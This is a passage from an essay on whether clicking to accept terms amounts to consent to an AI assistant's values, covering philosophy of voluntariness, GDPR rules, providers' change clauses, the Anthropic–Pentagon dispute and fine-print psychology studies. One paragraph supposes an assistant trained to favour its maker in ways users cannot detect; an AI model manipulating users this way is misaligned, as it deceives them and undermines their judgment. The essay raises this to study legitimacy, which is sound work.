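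Her agent would have more trouble with another AI's values. She can easily tell it never to share her recordings, but she may have no settled opinion on how an assistant should discuss immigration. The agent could predict her opinion from her past conversations, but even a correct prediction would show only that she would have agreed if asked, which Simmons distinguishes from consent.

The agent may also have a conflict of interest. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses its access to collect training data for its provider, and argues that this would violate its relationship with the user. A bias in how the agent judges other companies' terms would be much harder to detect than that. The journalist also has to accept the provider's terms before the agent can read any others for her, and the provider's value choices may then affect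 which other services the agent accepts.

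## Whether users can refuse or change the terms

A user who dislikes the terms can close the page, so a provider can fairly say that nobody forced her to sign up. But people sometimes agree to things because every alternative is terrible, and in those cases the absence of force is weak evidence of consent.

### What makes acceptance voluntary

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, Daisy lives in a desert city. She is free to leave, but she would die on the way, so she stays. Wendy's city has an electric fence that nobody can cross, but she has everything she wants there and would stay anyway. On Olsaretti's account, Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy doesn't, even though only Daisy is free to leave.

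Robert Nozick proposed a different test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When other people's actions limit someone's options, that person's choice is involuntary only if the others had no right to act as they did. By that test, a company that offers a chatbot on its own terms doesn't make a user's acceptance involuntary, however badly the user needs the chatbot, because the company was entitled not to offer one at all.

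Most users pass both tests. Unlike the man on Hume's ship, who can leave only by jumping overboard, they can decline a chatbot and try a rival or do the work themselves. A freelance translator whose clients now expect AI speed and prices is in a position closer to Daisy's. Switching providers also won't help her if she objects to a clause they all use.

Wendy's case, by contrast, shows that a user with no alternative may still accept voluntarily, because she likes what she is getting. A provider that looks only at its list of accounts can't tell which users are like Wendy and which are like Daisy.

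### "Freely given" consent in European law

The GDPR makes a similar idea into a legal standard. Consent to the use of personal data isn't freely given if people have no genuine choice, or can't refuse or withdraw without detriment. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, applied the standard to "consent or pay" in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024). Under this model, users of an online service either let it track them for targeted advertising or pay a fee, and those who do neither usually can't use it. The law firm Hunton reports in *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models* that three regulators asked for the opinion after Meta adopted the model for Facebook and Instagram, and that the opinion isn't binding.

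Suppose a woman in Bergen has a daughter whose football club arranges everything through a social network. The network charges €10 a month to avoid tracking. The Board would first consider *detriment*. The fee must not be so high that it stops her choosing freely, and if she neither pays nor consents to tracking, she loses touch with the club. The Board would also look for an *imbalance of power*, which depends on the network's position in the market, how much she relies on it, and whether she can leave without losing her contacts.

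*Conditionality* means that the network must offer an equivalent version without the tracking, if necessary for an appropriate fee, because it doesn't need to track her to deliver messages. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2023 case against Meta. Finally, *granularity* means that she must be able to accept one use of her data and refuse another. The Board concluded that large platforms will fail these tests in most cases if they offer only a choice between tracking and a fee. It wants them to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data.

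The opinion covers only advertising on large platforms, and GDPR consent is legally separate from accepting a contract. The analogy only partly applies to an AI's values. Refusing a chatbot's terms usually causes the user less detriment, because a chatbot works just as well if her friends have chosen another one, though she may lose saved conversations by switching.

A bigger problem is that users can refuse only a few things separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, with some exceptions, and OpenAI's users can reject its arbitration clause within 30 days of opening an account. Users can also adjust many of an assistant's defaults, but they can't accept the service while refusing one of its hard rules.

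Conditionality is the consent requirement that applies least well to an AI's values. A social network can run without tracking anybody, but an assistant asked for a cigarette company's business plan has to respond somehow, and any response reflects a value choice. The closest thing to an equivalent alternative would be the same assistant with a different rule. Providers can offer that for tone or political bluntness, but hardly for help with poisons.

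### What providers can change after the click

Even a freely given acceptance may become outdated, because all three companies reserve the right to change both the contract and the product. Their terms for users outside Europe differ mainly in the notice of changes they promise.

| Provider | Changes to the terms | Changes to the service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, if a change materially harms the user; other changes apply once posted | May update the service; promises notice of price rises and closure |
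| Anthropic | Posts the new terms or gives notice another way, with no minimum period; continued use counts as agreement | May modify the service "at any time without notice" |
| SpaceXSI | Changes the date at the top of the page if the change is material; continued use counts as agreement | May modify it for any reason, or for none where the law allows |

OpenAI promises the most, although it is the first to judge whether a change harms users. A Grok user has to revisit the page and compare dates, an arrangement similar to the one that failed in *Trimble v. Entrata*. Supplementary documents can change too. OpenAI's main terms date from January 2026, but it updated its Service Terms, which prevail in a conflict, on 13 November. Someone who signed up in February now has a partly different contract without having clicked again.

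All three companies promise to notify subscribers before a price increase takes effect, so that they can cancel. The companies could presumably also give notice before changing how the assistant handles politics, but none of them promises to do so in these contracts.

SpaceXSI's European terms are stricter and require the company to have a "reasonable and valid basis" for changing the service. But the examples in the terms include business changes due to "policy, financial circumstances or other directional changes". If a new owner wanted Grok to be more conservative, the company could argue that this was a directional change.

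### One subscriber and one model update

Suppose Marta pays for an AI assistant partly because it gives her frank opinions on local ballot measures. In March the provider releases a new model, whose answers give the arguments on each side but no opinion on which is stronger. The terms haven't changed, so she gets no notice and has nothing to accept. She discovers the change in October, when her ballot arrives.

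Marta can complain. She can also tell the assistant to be frank, but that will work only if the provider lets users make that choice. She can cancel, though she probably won't get back what she has already paid. Or she may decide to stay because the assistant has her medication schedule and her late husband's recipes.

Staying doesn't show that Marta has accepted the new behaviour. Under Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's wording, continued use signals agreement to updated terms, and hers haven't changed. If she accepted any approach to ballot measures with her original click, it was the frank one. Like the librarian who stays for the cataloguing, she may prefer the whole package to leaving and still dislike the new approach.

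Marta would have somewhat stronger rights in Belgium. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company that changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working must have a valid reason stated in the contract and tell the consumer clearly about the change. If the change harms her use of the service more than slightly, she can end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the old version. A court would have to decide whether losing a frank opinion is a harm, since some users, such as her neighbour, might prefer the change.

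Users occasionally get a change reversed. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. So protest can influence a provider, but it gave these users no right to be consulted, and it favoured people who were attached to the old model over those who were glad it was gone but didn't say so.

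### Whether competition gives users better terms

If Marta can take her money elsewhere, companies might compete to offer her better terms. Marotta-Wurgler tested a version of this idea in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (2008), using 647 software licences from many parts of the industry. She scored their terms by whether they were better or worse for the buyer than the rules American sales law applies when a contract doesn't address an issue. She compared the scores with each market's concentration and each company's market share.

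She found little evidence that companies with market power imposed worse terms. Dominant and small companies offered buyers similar terms, as did companies in concentrated and competitive markets. Nearly all the licences favoured the seller more than the default rules did.

The result casts doubt on the view, which Kessler partly held, that monopoly is to blame for one-sided terms, and also on Easterbrook's view that competition protects buyers. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone opens a licence, so a company with ten rivals has little more reason to improve it than a company with none. However, the study compared companies at one time and didn't follow what happened when a new competitor arrived.

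Chatbot contracts look similar, since leaving is the main remedy all three providers offer users who dislike new terms. An AI's behaviour may be different, because users notice some of it. Someone who cares about crude humour, for example, has a real choice between Grok and Claude. Competition is much less likely to restrain a slant that nobody detects, for the same reason it doesn't restrain arbitration clauses.

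### When an employer or a school accepted

Some users never get to accept or refuse the terms. A hospital that buys an assistant for its staff accepts a business agreement, and a nurse who opens the assistant on a ward computer may see no terms at all. The hospital can also give the assistant standing instructions, so it has more say than she does over how the assistant answers her. The agreement binds the hospital, and her employment contract may require her to follow the hospital's rules, but neither amounts to her moral consent, since nobody asked for it. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, even an employee's explicit "yes" to her employer is suspect, because she may fear the consequences of saying no.

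An employee can also lose control of an account she opened herself. If she signed up with a work email address, OpenAI may move her account into her employer's account. The employer's administrator can then read her conversations and restrict her access. OpenAI promises to notify her unless her employer has already told her that it may monitor and control the account. Anthropic may also skip the notice if her employer is responsible for telling her.

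OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) are an agreement with the individual teacher. Her pupils haven't agreed to anything, although ChatGPT's account of the French Revolution may reach them through the lessons she plans with it. For teenagers who use Grok themselves, SpaceXSI requires a parent's permission and agreement to the terms. Parents have the authority to decide many things for their children, but a father who lets his daughter use Grok for chemistry homework hasn't shown what she thinks of it, or even what he thinks of its politics.

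### A customer with the power to negotiate

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was in a much stronger position than any of these users. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to a looser usage policy than the ordinary one. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

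In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

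Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and accused the company of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The company was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March.

Anthropic's case was partly that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

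The Department answered that a supplier shouldn't hold a veto over lawful operations. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. He later said the company had expected the military to call in real time for an exception. Thayer (2026) defends the Department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He stresses the uncertainty commanders face if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

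Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She added that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Anthropic under a 2018 supply chain law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the Department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

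The courts also emphasised different kinds of restriction. Lin described the military usage policy as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Department used Claude. The appeals judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Lin traced one such incident to a health agency using the ordinary commercial model. So even a customer this powerful had to deal with its promises and the AI's behaviour separately.

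Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month. By September, the Department was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

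The Department worked under both restrictions for about a year, and they were in force when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Months later, its leaders denied that the company had any right to impose the restrictions. If a sophisticated customer with its own lawyers can use a product while rejecting the provider's right to set the terms, a consumer's click is weak evidence that she accepts that right.

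If Anthropic had signed at 4:59 p.m. to avoid the ban, few people would have thought it approved of the new terms, and many would have doubted that it had consented freely.

### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Facebook once let ordinary users vote on its terms. After the protests of February 2009, it drafted new governing documents and put them to a vote that April. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of active users took part. About 665,000 people voted, and roughly 74 per cent of them preferred the new documents. Turnout was about 0.3 per cent of Facebook's some 200 million users, well short of the 60 million votes needed for a binding result, but Facebook adopted the documents.

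Facebook users opposed the company's proposals in both 2012 votes. In June, about 340,000 people voted on changes to its data policy and terms, and 87 per cent opposed them. In November, Facebook proposed changes that included abolishing the voting system. About 669,000 people voted on these in December and 88 per cent opposed them, but Facebook had around a billion users by then, and a binding vote required about 300 million participants. Facebook treated the result as advisory and abolished the votes.

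A yes vote in Facebook's 2009 referendum is far better evidence of endorsement than clicking to accept terms, because Facebook asked users whether they preferred the new rules and they could say no without losing their accounts. But the result does not show what the 99.7 per cent of users who did not vote thought, and the voters may not have been typical, since people with strong opinions are more likely to vote.

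A binding vote could also support a company's right to apply the rules, because users would have helped make them. The turnout threshold undermined that support, since with so few people voting, everyone who stayed away in effect helped the company keep the final decision. Facebook could fairly reply that it would be just as odd to let 0.06 per cent of its users decide for a billion, but that doesn't mean the users who didn't vote supported the company's plans.

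### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI companies have so far asked samples of the public for advice instead of letting all their users vote. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or roughly 34 each (*Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024).

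The researchers built a "public constitution" from statements that had broad support in both opinion groups that Polis identified. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often told the AI what to do than what to avoid. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution by having the AI judge possible answers against the written principles. The two models did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

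Those were research models, so no customer's assistant changed at the time. But in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

In its August 2025 exercise, *Collective alignment*, OpenAI asked just over 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank several possible AI answers to value-laden requests and explain their preferences. Their rankings mostly agreed with those implied by OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes. It adopted some and postponed others. It rejected a proposal to allow more tailored political content, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting.

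Both exercises are much better evidence than a click that people endorse an AI's values, because they asked about those values directly. OpenAI's has an advantage, because people who agree that an AI should be "balanced" may still dislike the answer a balanced AI gives. Both are probably also better measures of opinion than Facebook's votes. A truly random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whereas 669,000 volunteers could be unrepresentative by any amount. But online panels aren't truly random, and people can agree on average while disagreeing fiercely about abortion or immigration.

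The exercises don't bear on whether any particular user is legally bound or has morally consented. Marta probably wasn't in either sample, and a thousand strangers can't consent for her. The exercises give mixed support to the company's right to decide. A provider that consults the public and publishes its reasons for rejecting a proposal is easier to hold to account, and some people will think that strengthens its right to choose. But the companies set the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt. A binding vote with a reachable threshold would support that right better than a survey, because every user could take part and the company could be outvoted.

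## Why people feel bound by terms they did not read

Hardly anybody reads an online service's terms, yet many people think that customers who accept a contract are bound by it. If users think this about a chatbot's terms, accepting them might give the provider some sociological legitimacy even where it falls short of moral consent. This depends on exactly what users believe, because a person can feel bound by a contract without thinking that the company had the right to write it. Researchers have studied this feeling mostly with invented stories about credit cards, car loans and surgery, and the experiments described here predate ChatGPT.

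### Blaming the customer

Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, asked 100 people to judge Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some participants read that the contract was two pages long, and others that it was fifteen. 76 per cent thought it reasonable to expect Kevin to read the short contract, compared with 34 per cent for the long one. But the length made almost no difference to whether they thought he had consented to the fee. 86 per cent thought he had with the short contract, and 82 per cent with the long one.

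Most participants also wanted hidden fees like this banned (82 per cent for the short contract and 88 per cent for the long one). On these figures, at least two-thirds of each group must have thought both that Kevin consented to the fee and that the bank shouldn't be allowed to charge it.

Another of Wilkinson-Ryan's experiments suggests that people judge whether someone consented partly by what happened afterwards. Participants read about Jill, who bought a car without reading the warranty, which excluded vandalism. On a seven-point scale, agreement that she had consented to the exclusion averaged 4.66 among those told only this and 5.55 among those also told that somebody had scratched her car with a key. A story about home insurance showed a smaller rise, from 4.80 to 5.20, which could more easily be due to chance. Wilkinson-Ryan's explanation is that people like to believe the market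 is fair, so they look for ways the victim brought the loss on herself.

Part of the reason is that people think they would have been more careful than others. In a third experiment, participants predicted that they would read 65 per cent of a three-page credit card contract and that the average consumer would read 33 per cent.

Small changes in wording can shift blame. When a story mentioned a retailer's "default policy" of sharing customers' addresses, participants blamed the customer about half a point more than the company. When the story said the company had recently changed that policy, they blamed the company slightly more. People might judge Marta, whose assistant stopped giving opinions on ballot measures, in the same way. "The assistant gives both sides" makes its behaviour sound like a fact about the product, while "the company changed its answers in March" reminds people that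 somebody chose that behaviour.

These are small studies of how people judge imaginary customers, but there is also evidence from real life. Wilkinson-Ryan cites research on homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth and kept paying because they considered the loan morally binding. *Justifying Bad Deals* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2020) also describes California employees who turned down better job offers. California courts refuse to enforce most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, but such a clause can still deter someone who believes it is binding.

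### When the fine print contradicts the seller

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) tested how far people consider a buyer bound by unread terms when the seller has lied about them. In their story, a car dealer tells William that a payment plan has no fees. William signs the contract without reading it, and it contains a $2.99 fee for every payment. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 57 ordinary people and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools how much they agreed with three statements.

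| Statement | Ordinary people who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 32% | 21% |

The two groups differed clearly on the first two statements, but the gap on fairness was small and could be due to chance. Most ordinary participants expected the law to side with a dishonest dealer but thought it shouldn't.

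In a second experiment, 100 people said what they would do in the customer's place. If the contract contained the fee, 73 per cent would simply pay, and 10 per cent mentioned legal action. If the dealer told the same lie but the contract didn't mention a fee, 15 per cent would pay and 57 per cent mentioned legal action. The experiment gives little support for Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's conclusion that fine print also discourages customers from warning others. Only five or six people in each group proposed to damage the dealer's reputation (10 per cent when the fee was in the contract and 13 per cent when it wasn't).

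Some of the 73 per cent may not have felt obliged to pay. Someone who expects to lose in court has a practical reason not to sue, even if she thinks she owes the dealer nothing.

In a third experiment, with 151 participants, the clause strongly affected how bound people thought the customer was, while the lie had little effect. One of its stories involved a phone plan that the seller called unlimited, although the company charged extra after 1,000 minutes a month. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far the customer was bound to pay. The average was 4.90 when the seller lied and the contract contained the limit, 4.83 when the contract contained the limit and nobody lied, and 2.14 when the seller lied and the contract did not mention the limit.

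If people reason about chatbots this way, a provider that advertises neutrality but disclaims it in the terms might get few complaints from users who discover a slant, even though that practice would count as deception under the consumer contracts Restatement.

### Consent obtained by a lie

Philosophers generally hold that a serious lie makes consent invalid, because the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers found that most Americans disagree. Participants rated consent from 0 to 100 in more than twenty stories. When a seller falsely told a couple that a house had no termite problem, participants rated the couple's consent to the purchase at 73 on average. Sommers repeated five of the stories, including this one, with a nationally representative sample and got the same overall result.

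Participants might have meant only that the couple said yes. To test this, Sommers compared two stories in which a woman agrees to sleep with a man. In one he lies about being married, and in the other he threatens to reveal her secret. She says yes in both, but the average rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. That difference, about 1.4 standard deviations, is very large for a psychology experiment.

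People also gave the deceived person's agreement some moral weight. In another story, a surgeon operates on a patient's bunion, knowing that she doesn't want the operation if her insurance won't cover it. Participants thought the surgeon deserved less punishment if he had tricked her into agreeing than if he had operated after she refused.

Some lies did undermine consent. In one story, a shopper doesn't care what he buys because he only wants reward points for a trip to Europe. Sommers found that people saw less consent when the clerk lied about which item the shopper was ordering than when the clerk lied about the points. People seem to ask whether the lie changed the basic activity, even if the person deceived cared more about something else. It isn't clear how they would apply this to an AI. They might see a hidden political slant as secondary, like the points, because the user still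 got a working assistant, but they might judge differently if the user had signed up for a voting guide.

Sommers cautions that a survey of what people think doesn't settle what is right. The results are therefore evidence only about sociological legitimacy. Even on that question, they show only whether people think a user consented, not whether people think the provider should choose its AI's values.

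### Giving up

Many people also accept terms out of resignation. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

Turow had found the pattern in an earlier survey. More than half of Americans didn't want to lose control of their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds*. Many gave companies their data in return for discounts because they expected marketers to get it anyway. Turow objected to marketers describing this as a trade-off that customers have rationally accepted.

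*Americans Can't Consent* (2023), a later report by Turow and colleagues, surveyed 2,014 adults in autumn 2022 and again found what it calls "dark resignation". Eighty per cent thought that what companies learn from their online behaviour could harm them, according to the Living Library, a research digest. The report concludes that genuine consent may not be possible under these conditions.

People also comply because refusing is awkward. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked 209 people in a laboratory to hand over their phones to be searched. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary, almost everyone did, but far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search reasonable. A web page exerts less pressure than a researcher standing in front of you, though Haun and Robinson argue in *Do You Agree?* that obedience to authority can also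 play a part in accepting clickwraps.

Draper warned in an interview published by the University of Sydney that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting, alone or together. This is one more reason not to treat users' silence as acceptance.

### Telling approval, obligation and resignation apart

Suppose three people click the same button to accept terms under which an assistant won't say which election candidate is better. Priya thinks this is a good rule. Tom would like an opinion, but believes he should stick to the terms because he agreed to them. Elena would like one too and feels no duty to the company, but she assumes every provider does what it wants.

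If a researcher asked, "Do you accept this rule?", all three would say yes. To identify Elena, the researcher would have to ask at least two questions, whether she wants a say and whether she thinks she could have one. To identify Tom, the researcher would have to ask a third, whether breaking the rule would be wrong.

Their behaviour would also differ if the circumstances changed. Suppose a certain phrase makes the assistant pick a candidate. The terms forbid users from typing it, but all three know nobody will be punished for it. Later the provider lifts the ban.

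| User | While the phrase is forbidden | After the ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, who approves | Doesn't use it | Doesn't use it |
| Tom, who feels obliged | Doesn't use it | Uses it |
| Elena, who has given up | Uses it | Uses it |

Real people don't always behave this predictably. Priya might try the phrase out of curiosity, and Elena might not bother. Many people probably have more than one of these attitudes, as Kevin's judges did when they held him to a fee they wanted banned. The test works better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

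### Williams's critical theory principle

Even a sincere belief in a provider's right to decide might not count for much if the provider created that belief. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", published posthumously in 2005, that a state must offer the people it rules a justification for its power. Under his "critical theory principle", their acceptance of the justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. If a king has every schoolteacher tell children that God chose his family, their belief in his divine right is no evidence that he should rule, though he might have some other claim to the throne.

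In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams framed the test as whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it.

The principle doesn't apply directly to an AI company, because the company can't arrest anyone. But courts enforce its contracts, and the basic objection is to circular support, which doesn't require force. For the same reason, an employer would ignore a reference that the applicant wrote.

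Much of the feeling of being bound passes the test, because people learn to keep their word from their parents, not from AI companies. The belief that an unread clause overrides a seller's promise does worse. Companies write these clauses, and in the phone plan experiment, adding one more than doubled the rating of how far the customer was bound. Wilkinson-Ryan's *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* argues that the mere existence of fine print discourages reasonable challenges to unfair deals. If Draper and Turow are right, companies also help to produce the helplessness that keeps their customers from objecting.

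In a fourth experiment, which comes close to testing Williams's question, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told participants about the laws that protect consumers from deception. This changed participants' views of whether the contract was legally and morally binding, but didn't completely remove their sense that the written terms were final. So part of that sense depended on a mistake about the law. The rest might be habit or a considered opinion that adults should read what they sign.

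Defenders of the contract form can reply that people learn all their norms from others, who often benefit from teaching them. Parents, for example, benefit when their child learns to keep promises. If a teacher's benefit disqualified a belief, nobody's acceptance of anything would count, including a citizen's belief in free elections if she learned it at a state school.

This reply refutes the crude version of the principle, on which any influence from the powerful discredits a belief. It is weaker against Williams's question, because people can learn how they really came to hold some beliefs and still have reason to keep them. The child can grow up, notice that her parents had an interest in her honesty, and still see that other people need to rely on her. Lucy's reliance on Zehmer's signature is the same kind of reason. William's belief that he must pay the hidden fee looks less secure,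 since he might give it up after talking to a lawyer.

The question is harder when a provider persuades its users openly. If it publishes its reasons for refusing certain questions about poisons, and those reasons convince a user, the provider has caused her acceptance, but learning this gives her no reason to change her mind. Unlike a credit card company, an AI company can also persuade users through its product, because they can ask the assistant who should decide how it behaves. If training made the assistant favour its maker in ways users couldn't detect, the company would have used its control over the assistant to win acceptance of that control, which is very close to the case Williams had in mind.

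Procedures that don't affect the outcome can have a similar effect. Wilkinson-Ryan describes an experiment in which researchers assigned people a number of tasks and let some participants comment on the number. Participants could see that the comments changed nothing, but those who commented still judged the procedure fairer and their share of the work more acceptable. So when a provider consults users about its AI's values, some of their goodwill might come from being asked, even if the provider ignores their answers.

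### A study that would separate the four claims

The statements about William's fees are a good model for a study of AI users. A single question about whether he had "agreed" would have hidden the gap between the 84 per cent who expected a court to enforce the fees and the 32 per cent who thought that fair. Researchers could recruit 2,400 people who already use chatbots and randomly assign them to four groups of 600, each trying a new assistant. The first group would see no terms before starting. The second would see a notice that continuing counts as agreement, and the third would have to tick a box. The fourth would tick the box and also answer whether they accept the company's right to decide how the assistant handles politics, and they could use the assistant even if they said no.

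Within each group, half would get an assistant that says which candidate it prefers and half would get one that refuses. After using it for a week, everyone would rate four statements in random order:

1. A court would hold me to the company's terms.
2. I have given the company permission to do what its terms describe.
3. The company has the right to decide how its assistant handles politics, even when I disagree with it.
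4. This assistant handles politics well.

If ticking a box only makes people feel bound, the third group should score higher than the first on statements 1 and 2 but not on 3 or 4. A higher score on statement 3 would be evidence that acceptance produces some sociological legitimacy. The researchers would also need to compare people who like the assistant's approach with people who don't. If only those who like it grant the company's right to choose, answers to statement 3 mostly reflect whether people like the approach. The fourth group would show whether asking people directly changes what they believe a week later.

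With 600 people in each group, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a sixth of a standard deviation. That is far smaller than the effects Sommers found, but one click is a much smaller event than a threat. To estimate how many users resemble Tom and how many resemble Elena, researchers could add the forbidden phrase to the terms of the groups that have them, then lift the ban halfway through the week. Participants would need to know that their payment didn't depend on obeying the rule, or fear of losing it would look like a sense of duty.

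To apply Williams's test, the researchers could then give half the participants a page explaining how fine print makes people feel bound even when it contradicts what the seller said, and the rest a page on an unrelated topic. Everyone would rate statement 3 again. A drop in the first group's ratings would suggest that they had believed in the company's right partly because they didn't know what caused that belief. But some might lower their rating because they had guessed what the researchers expected. A third page, with the best reasons for enforcing unread terms, would help check for this, as would asking everyone again a month later.
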